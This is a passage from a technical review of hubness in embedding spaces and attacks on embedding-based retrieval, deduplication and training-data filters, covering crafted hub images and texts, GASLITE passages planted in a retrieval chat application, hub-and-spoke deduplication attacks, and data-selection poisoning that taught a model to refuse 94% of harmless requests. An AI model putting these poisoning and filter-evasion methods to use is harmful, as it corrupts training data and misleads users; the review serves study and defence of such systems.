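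Nielsen and Hansen tested two other methods. The first, f-norm, works on each dimension separately. It draws one random number per item from a standard normal distribution, then replaces the smallest value in that dimension with the smallest random number, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The items keep their order in every dimension, but each dimension has a mean of about zero, which removes the shared direction. Finally, f-norm scales every embedding to length 1.

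The second method, mutual proximity, changes the similarity scores, not the embeddings. It measures how unusual a similarity is for each of the two items. Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.7 with a hub. This may be higher than 95% of the document's similarities but only 50% of the hub's. In a simple version of the method, the score is the product of these two shares, 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. For two documents on the same subject, each among the other's closest 3%, the score is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. The hub loses its advantage because high similarities are common for it.

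The table shows the skewness on 20 Newsgroups before and after these corrections.

| Model | No correction | f-norm | Mutual proximity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 | 2.15 | 13.06 | 1.89 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 | 2.22 | 16.24 | 1.88 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 | 2.32 | 15.80 | 1.98 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 | 2.53 | 11.20 | 2.05 |

Mutual proximity on its own lowered the Robin Hood score but raised the skewness. It evened out the counts of most posts but left the ten blank ones above 100, so the blank posts stood out more. With both methods together, a classifier that labels each post by its nearest neighbours made 7% to 9% fewer errors. On AG News and Yahoo Answers, where hubness was already low, the error rates barely changed.

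For cross-modal search, Wang and colleagues reduce the score of any item that is similar to many entries in two reference sets, one for each kind of data. For one model, this put the right video first for 48.8% of text queries, up from 46.3%. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports a method that lowers skewness more than an earlier normalisation technique.

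The computation required may limit the use of such methods on web-scale data. Exact mutual proximity needs the similarity of every pair of items, which SemDeDup's clustering is meant to avoid, but Feldbauer and colleagues provide approximate versions whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. SemDeDup's published steps include no correction for hubs, and adding one would mean choosing a new threshold. In the space where random pairs have an average similarity of 0.49, removing the shared direction lowers that average to about 0. A pair at 0.9 falls to (0.9 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.80, so a developer who kept the old threshold of 0.9 would miss duplicates that the uncorrected filter had caught.

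## Laboratory attacks: documents built to look similar to everything

Natural hubs among texts are usually weak, but an attacker can try to build a stronger one by finding an image, sound or text whose embedding points in the direction of the collection's mean. Researchers have built such hubs to test search engines and automatic scores for captions and translations, so conclusions about training-data filters are mostly inferences from those results.

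### Semantic collisions

Earlier attacks targeted one text at a time. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) built texts that a model rates as similar to a chosen, unrelated text. They assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. On Quora questions, a paraphrase detector classified the crafted texts as paraphrases with an average confidence of 97%. When the researchers inserted crafted text into irrelevant articles, the articles' median rank in a document search rose from 1,000 to about 10. Many of the crafted texts were gibberish. In a system that suggests replies to messages, the crafted text was the top suggestion 99% of the time when it didn't have to make sense and 86% of the time when it had to read naturally.

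Song and colleagues pointed out that deduplication software might merge an attacker's text with someone else's, but they did not test this. Their attack also covers models that read both texts together and output a single score. Semantic deduplication embeds each text separately, so the 97% figure may not apply to it.

### Hub images and sounds

Unlike a collision, which has to resemble only one text, a hub has to resemble thousands of items at once. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tried to turn any image or sound clip into a hub without noticeably changing what people see or hear. An advertisement altered this way could come up in searches for cars, food or houses. They altered an image to move its embedding towards the mean embedding of 100 captions, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. They tested the attack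 on ImageBind, AudioCLIP and two versions of OpenCLIP (an open implementation of CLIP), all public models that embed several kinds of data in one space.

The main test used 25,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of human-captioned everyday photographs, to search 5,000 images. With ImageBind, one crafted image ranked first for 21,136 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Crafted images ranked first for 62% to 98% of captions on average, depending on which of the four models was used. With ImageBind, a correct image ranked first for only 11% of captions, down from 48%. A correct image was still in the top ten for 80% of captions, down from 81%, because a single hub takes up only one place in each list. Crafted sound clips ranked first for more than half of the text queries on both models tested with audio.

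The average similarities in ImageBind explain the result. A random image has an average similarity of 0.014 with the captions, and an image and its own caption average 0.311. The mean of the caption embeddings has an average similarity of 0.454 with the captions, the highest any item can reach. A crafted image reached 0.392, so captions were on average closer to it than to the images they describe.

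Searching for images with another image proved harder to attack. The researchers used bird photographs to search a collection of 200 others, one per species. The crafted image came first for only 5.5% of queries with ImageBind and 4.1% with one of the OpenCLIP models, although it was in the top ten for 88% and 91%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because embeddings cluster by kind of data. Two random images in ImageBind have an average similarity of 0.292, nearly as high as that of an image and its own caption. A similarity high enough to rank first when the query is a caption may therefore be too low when the query is an image. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since the bird collection was also much smaller and far more uniform than MS COCO.

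The researchers also tested a hubness-reduction method that lowers the score of any item close to many entries in a bank of typical queries. It worked against the hubs described so far. With ImageBind on MS COCO, it cut the share of captions for which the crafted image came first from 85.1% to 0%. But the method did little against hubs aimed at one concept. A hub aimed at all captions containing a particular word came first for 28.6% of them without the method and 22.9% with it. When the researchers grouped the captions by meaning into 1,000 clusters and aimed a hub at a single cluster, the figures were 100% and 95.3%.

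The correction detects items that are close to many queries of all kinds. A cluster contained 25 captions on average, so a hub aimed at one cluster is close to few entries in the bank and looks much like an image that really is relevant to those captions. A developer who added hubness reduction to a training-data filter would have the same difficulty detecting poisoned material on a single subject.

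All these attackers knew the encoder. To test attacks without that knowledge, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on each set of three models and tested them on the fourth. The hubs ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind and 76% on the OpenCLIP model whose image encoder ImageBind builds on, but for at most 0.2% on the other two. The attack also needed suitable sample captions. A hub built from descriptions of videos ranked first for 36% of the MS COCO captions, and one built from descriptions of birds ranked first for 5%.

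For image–text filters, the choice of encoder is often public. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) notes that most large public image–text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, were built with OpenAI's CLIP. An attacker targeting a new dataset of this kind could make a good guess at which encoder its filter uses.

### One caption for thousands of photographs

Hub texts are harder to make than hub images because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. But Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found one for each of ten CLIP-type models. Each hub text is a short, meaningless string of words and word fragments, chosen to maximize its average similarity to a set of MS COCO photographs. The researchers then paired each string with every photograph in two test sets. One contained other MS COCO photographs, and the other was nocaps, a collection designed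 to include objects that MS COCO captions don't cover. The table gives the average CLIPScore of the hub text and of human-written captions.

| Model | MS COCO, human | MS COCO, hub text | nocaps, human | nocaps, hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.654 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.663 |
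| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.729 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| Apple DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.737 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 0.837 | 1.023 | 0.841 | 0.814 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.628 |

On MS COCO, the hub text had a higher average than the human captions with all ten models. On nocaps, it had a lower average with five: OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (by 0.001), all three LAION models, and Apple's DFN5B at 378 pixels. That last model had favoured the hub text by the widest margin on MS COCO, where the hub text scored higher than the human caption for 90% of photographs, compared with 41% on nocaps. Some of the success evidently came from fitting the text to one kind of photograph.

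Deguchi and colleagues also tracked the embedding as they improved the text. It left the region where text embeddings usually lie and moved towards the centre of the image embeddings, where a caption gains the largest bonus according to the earlier decomposition of the CLIP score.

The result for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 can be compared with a real filter, because LAION used that encoder. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity times 2.5, so the hub text's average cosine similarity on MS COCO is

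0.842 / 2.5 ≈ 0.337.

Both this and the nocaps average of 0.326 are well above LAION-2B's threshold of 0.28. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filtering in DataComp, lists thresholds of 0.281 for ViT-B/32 and 0.243 for ViT-L/14, each chosen to keep the top 30% of pairs. The hub text for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averages 0.260 on MS COCO and 0.249 on nocaps, so it would narrowly pass the second threshold.

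Although the hub text's average score is above the threshold, some pairs would still fail. For ViT-B/32, its lowest score was 0.40 (a cosine similarity of 0.16), and the standard deviation was 0.08 (0.032 in cosine similarity). If the scores are normally distributed, about 96% of the MS COCO photographs would pass LAION-2B's threshold with the hub text as their caption. The human captions' scores had the same standard deviation but a lower average, so only about 77% of them would pass.

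These percentages apply to clean photographs of ordinary scenes. Web images also include logos, screenshots and product pictures, whose embeddings may have a different mean. Nobody ran LAION's filter on the pairs, and its pipeline has other steps, such as checking that a caption is in English, which a string of word fragments might fail. Deguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the text is unnatural enough for a language model or another encoder to detect. Their result is good evidence that CLIP similarity alone can't guarantee that a caption fits its picture, but they didn't measure how many of these captions would pass a complete pipeline.

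The same group had already found a hub for COMET, a metric that uses embeddings to grade translations (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2025, *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*). According to the version published in 2026, a single text scored 79.1% as a Japanese translation and 67.8% as a German translation of a whole set of English sentences. Both scores were higher than those of M2M100, a general translation model that translated each sentence separately. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention that developers use metrics of this type to filter translated sentence pairs for training. However, the attack was on a version of COMET that also uses a reference translation. Sentence pairs from the web usually come without one, so a filter would need a different version.

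### Passages built for text search

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked text search with a method they call GASLITE. Each crafted passage opens with a statement the attacker wants people to read, such as an insult to Harry Potter. The remaining text moves the passage's embedding towards the average embedding of the targeted queries. The researchers added such passages to MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, and counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one crafted passage appeared in the top ten results.

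When the attacker knew the exact query, the crafted passage ranked first for all 50 queries on each of nine encoders. The statement alone never reached the top ten. In a more realistic test, the attacker wanted to reach all queries on a subject, such as vaccines, mortgages or Harry Potter. The researchers built the passages with half of the queries on each of eight subjects and tested them on the other half. In the hardest test, they built the passages with a sample of 25,000 queries on all subjects and tested them on about 7,000 others. The table gives the success rates.

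| Encoder | Similarity measure | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
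| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten passages, about one part in 880,000 of the collection, were enough to reach most queries on a subject with six of the nine encoders. Reaching queries on all subjects was much harder, and a single passage achieved almost nothing. This fits the earlier calculation, in which documents on the same subject crowd a hub out of the list. To see whether better wording would help, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well hypothetical passages would do if their embeddings lay exactly on the average of the targeted queries. In the single-subject tests, the real passages achieved most of that success with every encoder, so the main limit on the attack is how the queries are spread out.

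The two Contriever models were by far the easiest to attack. Both rank passages by dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the embeddings' lengths as well as their directions. A passage with a very long embedding can therefore outrank others for any query that points even roughly the same way, and the crafted passages did have unusually long embeddings. But the dot product alone does not make an encoder easy to attack. ANCE and mMPNet also use it, and they did better than Arctic, which uses cosine similarity. ANCE may have resisted because it ends with a normalisation step that keeps the lengths nearly constant. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open what protected mMPNet.

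Among the five encoders that use cosine similarity, those with a stronger shared direction tended to be more vulnerable. If all queries lie in a narrow cone, one passage can be close to many of them. Arctic, the encoder behind the FineWeb-Edu classifier, has a strong shared direction, and MiniLM has a weak one. Ten passages succeeded for 79% of queries on Arctic and 38% on MiniLM. The pattern has exceptions. A query and an unrelated statement had an average similarity of 0.40 under GTR-T5 and only 0.17 under Arctic, yet Arctic was much easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif report a correlation and do not claim to have found the cause. Researchers have also used the shared direction to mislead classifiers built on text embeddings.

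The passages kept working after ordinary processing. The researchers inserted ten of them into the Harry Potter novels and loaded the books into a chat application that looks up passages before it answers. They did not control how the application split the text into chunks, so some chunks mixed crafted passages with the novels' own sentences. A chunk with the planted statement still came up for 65% of 20 questions about Harry, compared with 5% when the researchers planted the statement alone. A check for improbable wording can remove the basic passages, but versions written to read more fluently kept most of their success.

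### From search results to training-data filters

In a search, a crafted item succeeds only if it is closer to the query than nearly all its rivals. In a filter with a fixed threshold, such as FineWeb-Edu's or LAION's, an item passes if it scores above the threshold, regardless of how other items score. DataComp keeps the top 30%, so its thresholds depend on the whole collection, but adding one item to billions hardly changes them.

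This makes a CLIP filter easier to attack. Deguchi and colleagues also added their hub text for ViT-B/32 to the MS COCO captions and used photographs to search them. The share of photographs with a correct caption ranked first fell only from 50.5% to 44.2%, because many photographs had a caption that was closer than the hub text. Those closer captions would not affect a filter, which compares each image-text pair with a threshold. By the estimate above, the same text would pass LAION-2B's threshold with about 96% of the photographs. Search results can therefore understate a hub's effect on this kind of filter.

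Semantic deduplication is harder to attack with a hub, because its threshold is usually far above the highest average similarity any item can reach. For images in ImageBind, that limit is about √0.292, or 0.54, so a crafted hub would look like a duplicate of very few of them. A collision with one chosen text is more plausible. When Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted passages to match a single query each, the average cosine similarity between passage and query was 0.95 to 0.98 for four of the five cosine encoders and 0.83 for the fifth, Arctic, even though each passage opened with an unrelated toxic statement. The four higher values exceed a threshold of 0.9 but not NVIDIA's default of 0.99. The targets were short search queries, so the figures may not hold for whole web pages.

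Being a hub does not in itself help a document pass a linear quality classifier. GASLITE's success against Arctic shows that someone can write text to move that encoder's output in a chosen direction, but not that the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which adds its own scoring layer, would accept GASLITE's passages.

An attacker who supplies both an image and its caption may not need a hub, because they can choose a pair that matches. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned pictures with a company's logo worked into the scene, which teach an image generator to add the logo unprompted. Adding the logo barely affects the CLIP score, and the paper infers that such pictures would pass a CLIP filter if the originals scored well. A hub is useful mainly when the attacker wants a mismatch, for example to teach a model a false association between a picture and a word. Deguchi and colleagues' text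 is poorly suited to this because it has no meaning to associate with a picture. A hub image is more useful because it can pass with many different captions.

No published study appears to have run a crafted hub through a real training-data filter. Testing LAION's threshold this way would be simple, requiring only the public encoder, the hub text and a sample of web images. The closest tests did not use hubs. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that filtering by CLIP score lowered one poisoning attack's success by 100 percentage points and another's by only 2. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a test of poisoned text on three published text pipelines.

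The best evidence that attackers can adapt their material to a real selection method comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, tested six methods that score instruction–answer pairs and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores reflect qualities such as difficulty or usefulness for training, not closeness to many neighbours. The researchers acted as a data supplier who wants harmful examples selected and can score drafts with a copy of the method.

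IFD, a method that selects data by difficulty, raised the share of examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests to 1.21 times their share of the original pool. After the researchers adapted the examples to IFD, the factor was 6.07, and the model trained on the selected data refused 94% of harmless requests, up from 0%. The results depended heavily on the combination of method and harm. IFD selected none of the adapted examples of insecure code, but DEITA, a method that selects data by quality, raised their share by a factor of 6.67. DEITA slightly reduced the share of examples that teach needless refusals, to 0.93 times the original. A method that resists one kind of poisoned example can therefore favour another, and the same may be true of filters that use embeddings.

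## Laboratory tests of deduplication

An attacker has a better chance against semantic deduplication with a single target than with a hub. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) crafted near-duplicates of chosen images and ran them through a public deduplication tool to find out whether a given image had been in a model's training data. Their results therefore measure privacy leakage, and any conclusions about poisoning are inferred from them.

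### Hub and spokes

When a filter removes near-duplicates, whether it keeps one item can depend on whether another is present. Suppose an attacker publishes a near-copy of an image and later finds that a model never trained on it. The original was probably in the collected data, and the filter deleted the near-copy as a duplicate. A single near-copy gives only weak evidence if the filter keeps one item of each pair, because it may keep the near-copy and delete the original. Adding more copies doesn't help if they are all alike, because the filter deletes most of them whether or not the original is present.

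Debenedetti and colleagues solved this with items that are each a duplicate of the target but not of one another. They call the target the hub and the crafted items the spokes. (The target need not be a hub in the earlier sense of having many neighbours.) Let t be the target's embedding, with length 1, and let u₁, u₂, … be directions at right angles to t and to each other. The embedding of each spoke is

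eᵢ = α t + √(1 − α²) uᵢ.

This also has length 1, and its similarity to the target is eᵢ · t = α. In the dot product of two different spokes, every term except αt · αt is zero, so their similarity is α², which is less than α.

With α = 0.9, the spokes have a similarity of 0.9 to the target (an angle of about 26 degrees) and 0.81 to one another (about 36 degrees). A tool with a threshold of 0.9 therefore matches every spoke with the target but doesn't match the spokes with one another. A space of d dimensions can hold d − 1 such spokes, which is hundreds for most encoders.

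The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold exactly. If the spokes have similarity s to the target, the construction works for any threshold above s² and no higher than s. Spokes built for 0.9 work for thresholds between 0.81 and 0.9, and spokes built for 0.93 work between about 0.865 and 0.93. When Debenedetti and colleagues varied the threshold by up to 2% in either direction, six crafted images survived on average if the target was absent and only one if it was present. They conclude that randomising the threshold would not stop the attack. But the range narrows as the threshold rises. For NVIDIA's default of 0.99, s would have to be between 0.99 and about 0.995, which leaves little room for error in making the items.

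### What the experiment measured

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose 250 targets at random and created up to eight images for each. Each crafted image had a wrong label and a small checkerboard pattern in one corner, so that a model trained on it would memorise it. They combined the crafted images with a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, deduplicated the data with imagededup, and trained classifiers on what remained. They used imagededup's default settings, which compare embeddings from the image network MobileNetV3 at a threshold of 0.9. If a classifier showed no sign of having learned the wrong labels, the attacker concluded that the filter had deleted the crafted images and that the target had been in the data.

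The table shows the share of present targets that each attack detected while wrongly flagging 0.1% of absent ones as present. The standard attack, LiRA, adds nothing to the data and relies only on the model's output for the target.

| Deduplication rule | Crafted images per target | Standard attack | Attack through deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-duplicates, delete all | 1 | 6.2% | 99.6% |
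| Exact duplicates, keep one | 1 | 6.2% | 45.6% |
| Near-duplicates, keep one | 8 | 6.5% | 96.0% |

An earlier attack, Truth Serum, shows why the spacing matters. It inserts identical mislabelled copies of the target. With eight copies and no deduplication, it detected 30.5% of the targets that were in the training data. When the tool kept one of each group of near-duplicates, detection with several identical copies fell to 0.1%, because the tool removed the surplus copies whether or not the target was present.

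### What the geometry implies for data integrity

The attack by Debenedetti and colleagues works only because the filter deletes data. They note that under the "delete all" rule, the correctly labelled target never reaches training. An attacker would need only to publish a copy of a legitimate document to remove it from a dataset that uses this rule. They report that developers have used both rules in practice, and that "delete all" is simpler to implement. They did not measure whether the deletions harmed the model.

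The same paper reports an experiment in which one contributor suppressed another, using model updates instead of documents. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the changes. FoolsGold, a defence against poisoning, gives less weight to participants whose changes are too similar, on the assumption that they are colluding. Debenedetti and colleagues added a participant with 50 photographs of the person who appeared in most of a target participant's pictures. FoolsGold then gave both participants so little weight that neither contributed much to the model.

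The effect of eight spokes on semantic deduplication depends on which duplicate the program keeps. SemDeDup prefers items far from the centre of their cluster. If c is the direction of that centre, a spoke's similarity to it is

eᵢ · c = 0.9 (t · c) + 0.44 (uᵢ · c).

Unless the attacker chooses otherwise, uᵢ is nearly perpendicular to c because the embedding space has hundreds of dimensions, so the second term is close to zero. If the target's similarity to the centre is 0.70, each spoke's is about 0.63. The spokes are farther from the centre than the target, so SemDeDup's rule favours keeping them over the target.

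The next table gives the predicted outcomes if the target and all eight spokes fell into one cluster and the threshold linked the spokes only through the target. No one has tested these predictions.

| Rule | Target | Spokes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every item that has a duplicate | deleted | 0 |
| Merge linked items into a group, keep one at random | kept 1 time in 9 | 1, unless the target is kept |
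| Merge linked items into a group, keep the farthest from the centre | deleted | 1 |
| NVIDIA's "hard" order (farthest first, the default) | deleted | 8 |
| NVIDIA's "easy" order (nearest first) | kept | 0 |

The "hard" order gives the attacker the best result. The spokes come first and none duplicates another, so the program keeps all eight. The program then reaches the target and deletes it.

The "easy" order reverses this, but an attacker who knows about it can defeat it by tilting the spokes towards the centre. In the example, tilting all eight enough to put them nearer the centre than the target is would raise their similarity to one another only from 0.81 to about 0.82, still well below 0.9.

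Under some rules, a single crafted document could also cause many legitimate ones to be deleted. If it lay at the centre of a tight cluster, like the central paper in the earlier example, the "easy" order would keep it and remove most of the cluster, and "delete all" would remove it and every paper that matched it.

An attacker who only wants poisoned data to survive deduplication doesn't need a target. Eight versions of one false claim, each with a similarity of 0.81 to the others, would all survive deduplication at a threshold of 0.9. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, which comes close to testing this, most of the crafted images survived when their target was absent, even though the images in each set shared a wrong label and a visible mark.

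Versions of a passage that differ in wording can still reinforce each other in training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into a book and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model further on 100 such books. They measured how well the model's predictions separated passages it had seen from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave 0.90, ten versions with four tokens changed gave 0.87, and ten with 32 tokens changed gave 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which covers the version of the study published in *Nature Communications*, reports that copies with 10% of the text changed kept 60% to 80% of the effect of exact ones. These experiments measured memorisation of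 harmless passages, so they show only that poisoned documents with varied wording could reinforce each other.

Semantic deduplication limits this attack somewhat. If the spokes fall into a different cluster from the target, deduplication keeps both the spokes and the target. The attacker must also produce documents with the required embeddings, which is harder for text than for images.

### Tests on text and on other filters

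Debenedetti and colleagues extended their attack to text filters that compare wording. Some developers delete any run of k tokens that appears in more than one document. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a medical form except the patient's diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker publishes a set of strings that overlap with the completed form. If the diagnosis is correct, the filter removes the overlapping parts and leaves the same short remainder in every string in that set, and the model learns this remainder. To identify the diagnosis, the attacker tests which set's remainder the model most likely learned. The attack relies on exact token matches, so it provides no evidence about text embeddings.

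No published study appears to have tested hub-and-spoke documents on semantic deduplication of text. The closest evidence that someone could make them comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who succeeded in matching passages to single search queries. Spokes would need to match a whole document just as closely while also being far apart from one another.

In *RETSim*, a 2023 paper from Google, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues tested how well deduplication methods find altered text. They changed up to a quarter of the words and characters and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs in texts from 41 languages, then checked whether each method ranked the original first among 10,000 texts per language. MinHash did so for 54% of the altered texts, four general-purpose encoders for 82% to 94%, and RETSim, a small encoder trained for this task, for 98%. The general-purpose encoders handled changes to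 words and sentences well, but misspellings less well. An embedding filter is therefore harder to evade by editing than MinHash is, although this MinHash used only ten hash functions, compared with FineWeb's 112. A method can also rank the original first without scoring the two texts as similar enough to count as duplicates.

A later image study, *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), attacked a filter that uses a private set of images to select training data from a public pool. The filter scores each public image by its highest cosine similarity to any private image and keeps the highest-scoring images. The researchers planted public images that the filter would select only if a particular private image was in the set. With 100 private satellite images, they detected up to 21.4% of the images in the set, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

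The filter does not use captions, so the planted images could have unrelated captions, such as the name of a dish. Five of these mismatched pairs left a measurable trace in models trained on up to a million pairs. The test was again meant to detect private data, but a poisoner could use the same weakness to attach any caption to an image that passes the filter.

The attack could not detect private images that were not the nearest private image to any public one. These made up 98% of a medical collection and 34% of a collection of everyday objects. Wahdany and colleagues also tested adding random noise to the similarities before selection. On one set of 1,000 private images, the detection rate for an attacker who could see the scores fell from 98.4% to 5.4% with a little noise, and to 1.1%, close to chance, with more. They did not fully measure how much the noise lowers the quality of the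 selected data.

### Errors without an attacker

Semantic deduplication can also remove documents that merely resemble each other. The best recent evidence comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, in which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test questions, defined as training items from which a model could learn to solve the question. They embedded all of the model's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, took the 0.1% of items most similar to each question, and had a language model judge a sample of the pairs.

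Almost none of these closest matches were duplicates at the lower end of the similarity range. Above a cosine similarity of 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, 40% of all matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates.

The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because the judge missed some duplicates. In a check of 190 pairs against human labels, it recognised at least 96% of equivalent or identical pairs, but missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which one task contained the other, and 30.4% of such pairs from CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. It wrongly counted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. Each pair consisted of a test question and a training item, not two web pages, and a similarity of 0.8 is below most deduplication thresholds. The results show that high similarity doesn't prove duplication, but they don't measure the error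 rate of a working filter.

On MuSR, a test based on murder mysteries, training on semantic duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on very similar items that were not duplicates gave an accuracy of 65% to 69%. A filter that treats both kinds alike would therefore discard items that do not have the same effect on training as duplicates.

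A threshold can also miss nearly all duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.8 to embeddings from a different encoder, UniXcoder, and removed only 0.2% of the duplicates they had found for MBPP. They recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small classifier trained to recognise semantic duplicates.

Methods that compare wording, such as MinHash, also make false matches. In another test, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues used only the titles and abstracts of 100,000 scholarly articles, which share a lot of standard phrasing. Half of the articles had no duplicates. With each method's threshold tuned, MinHash wrongly flagged 6.2% of the articles without duplicates, and three general-purpose encoders flagged between 5.7% and 7.3%. On this evidence, embeddings are no more prone to false matches than MinHash when the threshold is tuned for the data.

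A similarity threshold that suits a small collection may remove too much from a large one. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), Kazdan, Levi and colleagues embedded about 190 million FineWeb-Edu documents with EmbeddingGemma-300m, the default encoder of NVIDIA's deduplication tool. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured each document's similarity to its nearest neighbour. The average similarity rose with sample size, as expected, but beyond about 10 million documents it rose faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, it began to exceed the trend at a tenth of that size.

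A fixed threshold will therefore flag a growing share of documents as a corpus grows, so a developer who tunes it on a small random sample will underestimate how much it removes from the full corpus. Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by tuning on a tenth of the clusters, because each of those clusters keeps all its documents. Kazdan and colleagues did not check how many of the additional close pairs were true duplicates.

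### Which groups lose data

Even when every match is correct, deduplication can change who appears in the data. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (*FairDeDup*, 2024) ran SemDeDup on FACET, a set of about 32,000 photographs that annotators labelled for people's apparent gender, skin tone and age. They also tested their own version, FairDeDup, which keeps the picture from each set of duplicates that best matches the group least represented in the cluster so far. The table gives the share of the data from groups outside the majority category, averaged over ten runs.

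| Labels counted | Before | After SemDeDup | After FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, non-binary or other gender | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% |
| Darker or other skin tone | 51.28% | 50.46% | 51.06% |
| Younger, older or other age | 44.74% | 43.62% | 44.06% |

SemDeDup lowered each share by only about one percentage point, and FairDeDup reversed between about a third and three quarters of each drop.

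The researchers also trained CLIP models on LAION-400M before and after removing half of it. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed, but the effects on fairness were mixed. The researchers tested the models on recognising 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation, and compared how often the models were right for different groups. SemDeDup increased the average gap between masculine- and feminine-presenting people from 0.104 to 0.113, and the largest gap for any one category from 0.303 to 0.346. It reduced the average gap between middle-aged and younger people from 0.063 to 0.059. FairDeDup improved on SemDeDup for gender and skin tone but raised that age gap to 0.075.

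These results suggest that a developer can choose which duplicates to keep for reasons other than accuracy, such as fairness or resistance to attack. However, the labels reflect annotators' impressions, and a rule based on embeddings inherits any bias in the encoder.

### Why developers still deduplicate

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that deduplication is still worth doing despite their attack, mainly because models are much more likely to memorise repeated data. Leaving the duplicates in would therefore expose more private information than the attack does. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, of the sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, a language model memorised 3.6% without deduplication and 1.2% after exact deduplication. The benefit disappeared for sequences repeated more than about 100 times, possibly because the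 filter had missed some near-duplicates.

Their second reason concerns differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any single item can affect the model. The guarantee covers one item at a time. If adding one item can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, adding n copies can change it by a factor of up to e^(nε), so the protection weakens exponentially with the number of copies. (Here ε is the privacy parameter, not SemDeDup's threshold.) *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) likewise concludes that deduplication remains necessary with differentially private training.

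The hub-and-spokes attack exposes a flaw in the combination. Adding one target to the data can make the filter delete eight other items, so a guarantee about changing a single item no longer holds. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this as an unfortunate trade-off and call for deduplication methods that don't create new leaks.

Kazdan and colleagues give another reason to remove semantic duplicates, which repeat a document's meaning in different words, as well as exact ones. They compared the changes that a document and its translation would make to a model's parameters. In small models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but their directions became more similar as models became more capable. Semantic duplicates therefore become more like exact repeats as models improve. They also trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited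 pools of documents with exact repeats. The repeats did little harm to the smallest models but more harm as model size increased. Exact repeats are a worst case for semantic duplicates, so leaving in paraphrases and translations probably does less harm.

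## Poisoned text run through published pipelines

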